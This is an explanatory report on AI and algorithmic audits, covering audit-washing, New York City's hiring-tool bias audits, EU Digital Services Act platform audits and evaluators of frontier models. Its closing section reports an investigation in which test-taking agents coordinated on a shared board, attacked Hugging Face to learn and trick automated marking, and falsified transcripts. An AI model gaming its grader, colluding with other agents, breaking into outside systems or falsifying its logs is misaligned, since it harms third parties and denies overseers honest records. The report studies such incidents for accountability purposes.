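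| SOC 2 report | An accountant has examined the controls it lists | How the AI behaves |
| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC has tested the named agent against known kinds of attack, and an auditor has reviewed the vendor's controls | How other agents, changed versions and new attacks would fare |
| Audit report on one use of a system | How the system performed on the chosen measures at that time | Harms that nobody listed |

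Buyers can find out more about an audit than the public can. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, model versions, tools and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. A job applicant rejected by a certified vendor's tool usually cannot get this information, because vendors normally show SOC 2 reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. The applicant can look up some certificates in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry nonprofit. The registry began accepting AIUC-1 listings in June 2026. But none of the certificates in the table shows that the tool treated that applicant fairly.

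### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safer or fairer than anyone has shown it to be. A well-documented case involves Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces. In October 2019 a three-person panel tested its software by searching for photographs of 834 American legislators in the company's collection of about 2.8 billion images taken from the web. The panel reported that Clearview was 100% accurate for every demographic group. It said it had used the same basic method as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which found in a 2018 test that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to arrest photographs.

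BuzzFeed News revealed the claim in February 2020, and the ACLU rejected the comparison. The ACLU had searched for politicians among 25,000 photographs of other people, so every match was a mistake. Clearview's panel searched a collection that probably included many clear pictures of each politician, so there was usually a correct match to find. The panel did not test people missing from the collection or blurred frames from security cameras, the conditions in which a false match could lead the police to the wrong person.

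Clearview later did well in the US government's accuracy tests, so a product can be good even when the audit used to sell it is misleading. This audit was misleading because it claimed to have repeated a test that was much harder than its own.

Evidence can be genuine but cover less than readers suppose. To remedy this, Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that each important record state whether the check was completed, which population it covered, and what the auditor left out and why. Clearview's record would have given the population as "current legislators", and a police chief could have seen how little they resemble ordinary suspects.

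### Missing tools

Auditors also lack tools for much of their work. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 audit practitioners and compared their needs with 435 available tools. Many of the tools help to set standards or evaluate a system's performance, but there is far less support for earlier and later stages of an audit, such as discovering harms and persuading someone to act on the findings.

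The warehouse auditor could easily find free software to calculate an impact ratio. That calculation would not show that the vendor's tool was rejecting applicants with career breaks, and the auditor would still need a way to obtain the vendor's records and get the tool repaired. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want shared infrastructure for accountability as well as better tests. Commercial firms have little reason to build all of it, since a client who pays for an evaluation may not want to pay for a campaign based on the results.

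### Making auditing a profession

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, and several organisations are trying to set professional standards. At ForHumanity, a nonprofit founded in 2016, volunteers write audit criteria. It also offers training and examinations for individual auditors and binds them to a code of ethics. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, a membership body launched in 2023, set out to write a code of conduct, develop training and eventually certify auditors.

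Established professional bodies also certify AI auditors. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers an advanced credential in AI audit. Data Centre Solutions' *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification* reports that holders of three existing qualifications in accounting, internal audit and IT audit may apply. The credential suits people who already know how to gather evidence and document a conclusion, but it leaves out most academics, journalists and community investigators. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 certification scheme* describes another credential for people who lead audits against the ISO standard.

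Auditors can prove in an examination that they know the subject, but clients can still reward them for leniency. A code of conduct could help if the professional body investigates complaints and expels members who break it. Even then, an expelled auditor can keep working unless clients or the law require membership. By contrast, in many countries only registered auditors may legally audit company accounts.

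The UK government has chosen to build up the AI assurance profession before regulating it. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* was published in September 2025, after research had counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK. The government considered certifying professionals, certifying audit processes and accrediting firms, and preferred to start with professionals because technical standards were still immature. It announced that a group of interested organisations would draft a voluntary code of ethics, followed by work on the skills auditors need and the information companies should give them. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

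This order makes sense while nobody agrees on what a good audit contains, since accrediting firms too early could lock in poor methods. But a voluntary code has the least effect on the firms most willing to sell an easy pass, and companies that want an easy pass can still hire those firms.

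## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City required bias audits of some hiring tools before anyone had settled who was qualified to do them. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the rules took effect on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer that uses a covered hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by race and sex, and must publish a summary of the results.

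### Which tools and auditors qualify

The city's enforcement agency set out the details in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give job applicants or candidates for promotion a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. Software that only transcribes an interview does not count. The result must also carry enough weight, which means that the employer does at least one of these things:

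- relies on the result alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

The warehouse company would need an audit if it based half of each decision on its tool's score and a quarter on each of two other criteria, but not if it gave all three equal weight, even though the software is the same. Outsiders rarely know the weights, so in practice the employer decides whether the law applies.

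The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer still hires the auditor, who does not need a licence or any particular qualification.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It also gives the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must keep the summary online for at least six months after last using the tool.

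Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice before using the tool. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, objected to this delay in a comment on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). The group had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year and said that waiting would prolong staff shortages. Under the rule, employers need not offer an alternative to the tool and must only explain how to request one if one is available. Some summaries of the law, including DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), nevertheless describe a right to opt out.

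Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost up to $547,500 a year. However, *Null Compliance* notes that the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advert.

### Calculating the impact ratio

If a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

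The tool's impact ratio for women is below the four-fifths guideline of 0.80, which the tool would have met if it had selected eight more women. US enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination.

Local Law 144 does not require a tool to reach a minimum score, so the employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city expected publicity and the risk of a lawsuit to push employers towards fairer tools. The federal part of that risk may be shrinking. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued against enforcement based on unequal outcomes.

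For tools that score applicants without selecting any, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median for all applicants. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The auditor must compare a tool's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection illustrates this with an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Some of the invented tool's results follow.

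| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

The comparison between men and women meets the four-fifths guideline, but only three of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic or Latino men.

Scoring above the median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 40 scorers, and 32 of them are men, the interview rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the ratio is 0.25. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, therefore recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

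The ratio also cannot show whether a tool would treat two otherwise identical applicants differently, which is what a paired test measures.

### How a disparity can disappear

A ratio based on few people is unreliable. If the tool had selected 20 of 50 men and 12 of 40 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the 95% interval for the 10-point gap would run from about 10 points in the women's favour to 30 points in the men's. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, giving a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of these women would raise the ratio to 0.90.

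The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still publish the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. Those 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants in the example. This exemption avoids alarms over one or two people, but it can leave a persistent disadvantage unexamined. Auditors had omitted 20% of the ratios in the reports that *Null Compliance* analysed, mostly for Indigenous groups. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also lists demographic inclusiveness among the problems its authors met while building software for these audits at Eticas.

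Pooling data from several employers makes small groups larger, but it can hide what happens at one company.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 160 of 400 | 160 of 400 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 200 of 500 | 180 of 500 | 0.90 |

Employer A may rely on the pooled audit and publish 0.90 if it gave the auditor its own data. An employer that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other companies' data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. For example, JetBlue and Pfizer posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to draw on the same analyses.

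Combining different jobs or stages of hiring can have a similar effect. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference too small to be statistically significant. But in shortlisting for jobs with mid-range salaries, the ratio was 0.786, which was very unlikely to be due to chance.

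Missing data can matter even more. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 144 of 400 women, an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 144/500, or 28.8%, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely because it requires all the missing applicants to belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, 28% could have been below 0.8.

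If an employer lacks enough real data, the auditor may use test data. In one audit, the test data were scores from a random number generator, which cannot be used to measure how the tool treats anyone.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents in October and November 2023, as job seekers might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 391 employers they examined, 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice to candidates. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices.

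A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover it. It may be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding a result it dislikes. It may have notified applicants by email or post, or put its documents where the students did not find them. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

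The employers' explanations point to the law's narrow scope. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. A lawyer said in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* that several clients had set audits aside after the final rule because they thought their staff were involved enough in decisions. The students' sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so the figures may not apply to shops or warehouses.

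Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, since a low ratio can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to early November 2024, and 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a single low one places it in the 53%. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

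Many of the reports were also unreliable or incomplete. More than half included a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, a practice that makes audit-washing easy.

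Even a careful report gives only the tool's ratio, not the ratio for human recruiters, who may be more biased. Job seekers therefore cannot tell whether asking for a human decision would improve their chances.

### What the auditors described

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors supported the law's aims but thought it ineffective. Several blamed its definition of a covered tool. Those who knew how the city had drafted the definition said vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow it.

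Auditors could do the arithmetic easily but had trouble getting the data. The law puts its duties on employers, but vendors often hold the records and may refuse to share them. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and believed this made bias impossible. Auditors also reported that people guessed these traits from names, although the rules prohibit it. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is female.

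The auditors also had considerable freedom to choose which records to include. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, for example, that the rules allow an auditor to leave out particular periods if the report discloses the omission.

The interviewees disagreed about independence. Some sold advice alongside audits and thought that working closely with clients improved the data. Others thought an auditor should only assess a tool. Some early audits were done by another department of the same employer. The interviewees earn money from audits or related services, and several auditors declined to take part, but those who did had little to gain from calling the audits easy to manipulate.

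The law did have some benefits. One auditor said that clients had documented their systems in one place for the first time, and that other staff could then question how the company used AI.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was ineffective, according to DLA Piper.

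The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that three of the 12 calls reached the right agency. If those calls were a random sample, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Even a 43% failure rate would be serious for a system that relies on complaints, and the city had received only two complaints in two years.

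The staff also re-examined 32 companies that the agency had already reviewed. The agency had found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report the agency's reply to the state audit. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The agency said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint forms, staff training, yearly checks on audit dates and more use of the city's technical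 experts. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

### Changes since the review, and laws elsewhere

The agency has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official who became commissioner in early 2026. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement, with algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions among the priorities. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025, and it is unclear whether the extra resources have led to any penalties.

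New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. It does not set a pass mark for the bias audits or create a public register of them, which Groves's and Gerchick's teams both recommended.

It is also unclear whether any other jurisdiction had copied the full model by late 2026, but several have chosen different rules. Colorado's law on bias in insurance algorithms, in force since November 2023, does not require independent audits, as Groves and colleagues note. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has required employers to disclose whether AI contributed to certain mass layoffs. A California bill that was awaiting the governor's signature in September would require a person to take part in decisions to dismiss or discipline workers, because employers could not rely on AI alone. New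 York's law doesn't require this, but employers there can avoid an audit by giving a person enough weight in their decisions.

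## Audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online services. These audits cover much more than New York's, which check one kind of software for one kind of harm. They include how the services handle illegal content, advertising and the risks from their recommender systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that nearly half of the companies running them are not American.

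The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. It had 159.1 million declared EU users (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). It has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so its first audit is still to come.

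### From risk assessment to published report

The DSA links several checks:

1. Every year the platform assesses the "systemic risks" of its service, including those that come from its algorithms. They include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The platform must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks.
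2. The platform takes measures to reduce the risks.
3. Under Article 37, the platform hires and pays an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with the DSA. It must give the auditor all relevant data.
4. If the auditor is not fully satisfied, it recommends changes. The platform has a month to adopt a formal reply, and must give reasons for rejecting any recommendation.
5. The platform publishes the risk assessment, the audit report and its reply within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information.

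*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* treats the platform's risk assessment as partly an internal audit, so the outside auditor is partly auditing another audit. The Commission can order the platform to make changes and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### What an auditor's opinion means

Article 37 bars a firm from auditing a platform if it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The firm must also promise not to sell the platform such services for 12 months after the audit. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It needs proven expertise in risk management and the technical ability to audit algorithms. The Commission's detailed rules set out how a platform must verify the capability and independence of the auditor it hires,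 according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

The auditor gives one of three opinions on each duty. "Positive" means that the platform complied, and "positive with comments" means that it complied but the auditor recommends improvements. "Negative" means that it did not fully comply. The auditor of Google's Play app store, for example, counted partial compliance as negative (Google, 2025). A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative.

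Deloitte, which audits some of the platforms, confirms in a summary of the rules that auditors must reach "reasonable" assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence. The auditor needs enough evidence to state whether the platform complied, whereas under the weaker standard of "limited" assurance it would report only that it had found no sign of a breach. A platform found compliant with reasonable assurance may still have mishandled some complaints.

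### The published rounds

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Among the social media platforms, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, which is not a Big Four firm.

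The table uses figures from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted 18 negative reports in the first round, while KPMG's 84% corresponds to 16. The two counts may differ in how they treat reports without an overall opinion.

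Readers learn very little from the overall opinion, because a negative opinion on any one duty makes it negative. A platform with one late notification and a platform with 20 serious failures would both get a negative overall opinion. If an auditor judges 50 duties and each has a 6% chance of a negative opinion, independently of the others, the platform's chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%.

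The figures for single duties are more useful, but they leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. They can also exaggerate differences between platforms. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions in 2024 to the highest share of any platform in 2025, but its auditor gave one opinion per article of the DSA, which KPMG then applied to every duty in that article. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit report by December 2025.

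In the second round, platforms most often failed in their duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of audit reports. Results for recommender systems seemed to improve, with negative opinions falling from between 13% and 25% on the various duties in 2024 to none in 2025. Auditors still wanted platforms to explain better how much weight each factor has in a recommendation.

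The third round was incomplete in early December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that generative AI now appears throughout the platforms' risk assessments. Google added to its assessment the risk of people using AI while thinking about suicide. X acknowledged that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. It mostly discussed images made elsewhere, although the Commission was investigating X's own chatbot, Grok, over such images. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites, but FTI rejected the argument.

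### What happened to a finding about X's recommender

In its 2024 audit, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems contributed to systemic risks. It found similar gaps for advertising, content moderation and the use of data. X said it had assessed data-related risks separately but did not provide the assessment.

FTI also criticised how X had treated its policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI expected X to consider whether the policy could also increase risk, since it keeps more of this content on the site.

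X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the law was still unclear and that the Commission, which was already investigating X, might reach a different conclusion. For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, a large accounting firm, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. KPMG found no negative opinion on any duty in BDO's report. X's record therefore looked better in 2025, although there was no sign that it had followed FTI's recommendations.

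X's case shows that the independence rules do not stop a platform from replacing a critical auditor. X may have had other reasons to change firms, and some EU audit laws require companies to change auditors periodically. Only one other platform from the first round, AliExpress, changed its auditor.

### Criticisms and replies

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two nonprofits that carry out uninvited audits, predicted some of these problems. In their joint response to the draft rules, AlgorithmWatch's *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, they warned that auditors might please platforms to keep lucrative contracts, and that the system would favour the Big Four, which often lack expertise in human rights. They asked for outside auditors to receive funding that does not depend on platforms, which could benefit groups like theirs. They also wanted auditors to consider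 other researchers' evidence. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* similarly warned that traditional auditors' standard methods and tight deadlines could crowd out more ambitious research methods.

The prediction about the Big Four was right. The evidence on leniency is mixed. Auditors gave most of their clients a negative overall opinion, which they would not have done if they were selling approval, but they were much more willing to find fault with missed notifications than with risk assessments. On the duty to identify and assess systemic risks, 32% of the 2025 opinions were positive, 45% were positive with comments and 5% were negative, while auditors reached no conclusion in the other 18%.

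Many of the comments were about procedure. The 2024 auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. To judge whether a particular feature should have had one, the auditors would have had to define a "critical" effect themselves.

The auditors also relied on platforms' own interpretations of the law. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined handling a complaint in a "timely" way as handling it within 72 hours. If an auditor accepts that benchmark, Facebook passes by meeting it, whether or not 72 hours is reasonable. Facebook also decided to treat users as frequent offenders, and block them for 24 hours, only after they had broken the rules seven times in a year.

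Auditors can point out that the Digital Services Act leaves many terms undefined and that the detailed rules refer to the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel argues that they still cannot assess compliance with a law without deciding what it requires. FTI, for example, used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear. Holznagel accepts that auditors would sometimes disagree, but thinks their disagreements would help regulators and platforms settle what the law means.

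Official guidance can also replace a platform's benchmark. In guidelines on protecting minors published in July 2025, the Commission said that asking users to state their age is not enough. Most companies now compare their practices with these guidelines in their risk assessments.

The auditors' treatment of algorithms is harder to defend. In its YouTube audit, EY stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems. It did check that the main factors in YouTube's recommender code matched the published description. This check can catch a false description, but it does not reveal what the recommender shows to particular users, such as depressed teenagers.

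Even simple tests seem to have been rare. The DSA requires large platforms to offer recommendations that do not depend on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this option on, but Holznagel found no mention of the problem in EY's audit. An auditor could have checked for it by selecting the option, then closing and reopening the app. The disappearance of negative audit opinions on recommenders in 2025 is therefore better evidence of improved disclosure than of safer recommendations.

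Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied audits of 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency practices. KPMG thought the platforms' risk assessments had matured by the second round, whereas Arning, in *Latest DSA Risk Assessment Reports Are 'Copy & Paste'*, reports that two civil-society groups found no relevant progress. Both could be right if the procedures improved but the assessments still missed important risks.

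### Researchers as a separate check

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers access to platform data without making them the platform's contractors. They choose their own questions, within the DSA's purposes, and do not have to give an opinion on the platform's overall compliance.

A researcher who wants data that are not public applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose funding and show that they can keep the data secure. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a request for the data. The platform can ask the coordinator to change the request, for example to protect trade secrets, but must propose another way to provide suitable data. A separate rule gives qualifying researchers, including some at nonprofits, access to public data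 without this vetting.

The detailed rules on researchers' access to non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. KPMG found that no vetted researcher had requested data during the period covered by the second round of audits. Auditors marked most of the access duties as not applicable in about half of the reports, and in the rest they assessed procedures that nobody had used. It is unclear how many researchers had received non-public data by late 2026.

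Researchers have more experience with access to public data, and some of it has been poor. In December 2025 the Commission found that X had broken the Article 40 rules on this access. Researchers could no longer collect the data independently, and X's official process put obstacles in their way, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

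### Audit opinions and the Commission's decisions

Audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) can rarely be checked against the regulator's later conclusions, because auditors often give no opinion on duties that the European Commission is investigating. In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's.

The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had recommended this approach in many cases, arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for skipping these duties, and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor could state what evidence it had examined and still reach a conclusion, as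 FTI did for X.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission found for the first time that a platform, X, had broken the DSA. Besides the fault in researchers' access, it found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and that its public library of adverts was inadequate (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). BDO's report, published shortly before the decision, gave no conclusion on these matters because the Commission had been investigating them since 2023. The decision did not cover systemic risk, the area FTI had criticised most.

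DSA fines totalled €870 million by December 2026, and AliExpress and Temu accounted for 86% of that, according to *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). AliExpress was fined €550 million, which leaves about €200 million for Temu. Audits had given the public little warning in either case. AliExpress's first auditor had declined to judge how the company handled systemic risks, and Temu had not published an audit a year earlier.

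Audits cover duties that the Commission has no time to investigate. Each year, auditors check every designated service's compliance with dozens of duties. By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, but had issued only one fine. In December 2026 it began a six-week consultation on how well the Digital Services Act works, including the role of outside groups in enforcing it.

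### What the EU AI Act asks of outside assessors

The EU's AI Act relies much less on outside auditors. For uses it classifies as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider usually assesses its own system before selling it. The vendor of the warehouse company's shortlisting tool could therefore meet the assessment requirement without letting an outsider examine the tool.

Some AI systems need an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has approved. These include certain biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied recognised standards, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, which creates a conflict of interest similar to the one under Article 37.

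The AI Act also has no equivalent of Article 40. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) criticise it in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* for giving researchers and civil society no right to data. They want both groups to have access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU has since finalised the Digital Omnibus, the package containing these changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026).

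The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test those models for systemic risks. They may skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, in which case the developer does not choose the evaluator.

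## Evaluators of the most advanced AI models

Few organisations have the skills and access to do the outside testing that the EU's code of practice calls for. The best-known evaluators of frontier models differ in who pays them and how they get access to a model.

METR, a nonprofit in California, became known for measuring how much work AI agents can do without help. OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release in 2025. In that evaluation, METR did not assess misuse or whether the model's aims matched its developer's. METR now also reviews companies' risk reports and investigates incidents, mostly with donors' money.

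Apollo Research, in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive people or hide what they are doing, and often works with the models' developers. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, builds tools for studying AI behaviour, including Docent, which helps people search large numbers of transcripts. Gray Swan is a security company, so it has a commercial interest in keeping its customers. It also pays outsiders to attack models.

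The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body founded in 2023. In about two years, it studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their skills in hacking, chemistry and biology. It also tests companies' safeguards, and the software they use to monitor their own AI agents, by attacking them. In 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so public funding does not guarantee access.

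The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with AISI in late 2024. In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

AVERI, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, designs standards for audits and leaves the audits to others.

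### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI later invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents left for one another on an improvised message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

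OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for another way to pass. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic marking worked so they could trick it. OpenAI had first reported that they broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because locking away the solutions would not fix impossible exercises or marking that agents can manipulate.

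The agents wrongly believed that the marking software would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the examples METR found were small, obvious experiments, but its search missed at least one known case, so the true share is probably higher. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

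The investigators had planned to stay for two days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample overrepresents attackers, so it cannot show how many agents used the board without attacking anyone. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the board, some of which overlapped with the first batch. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

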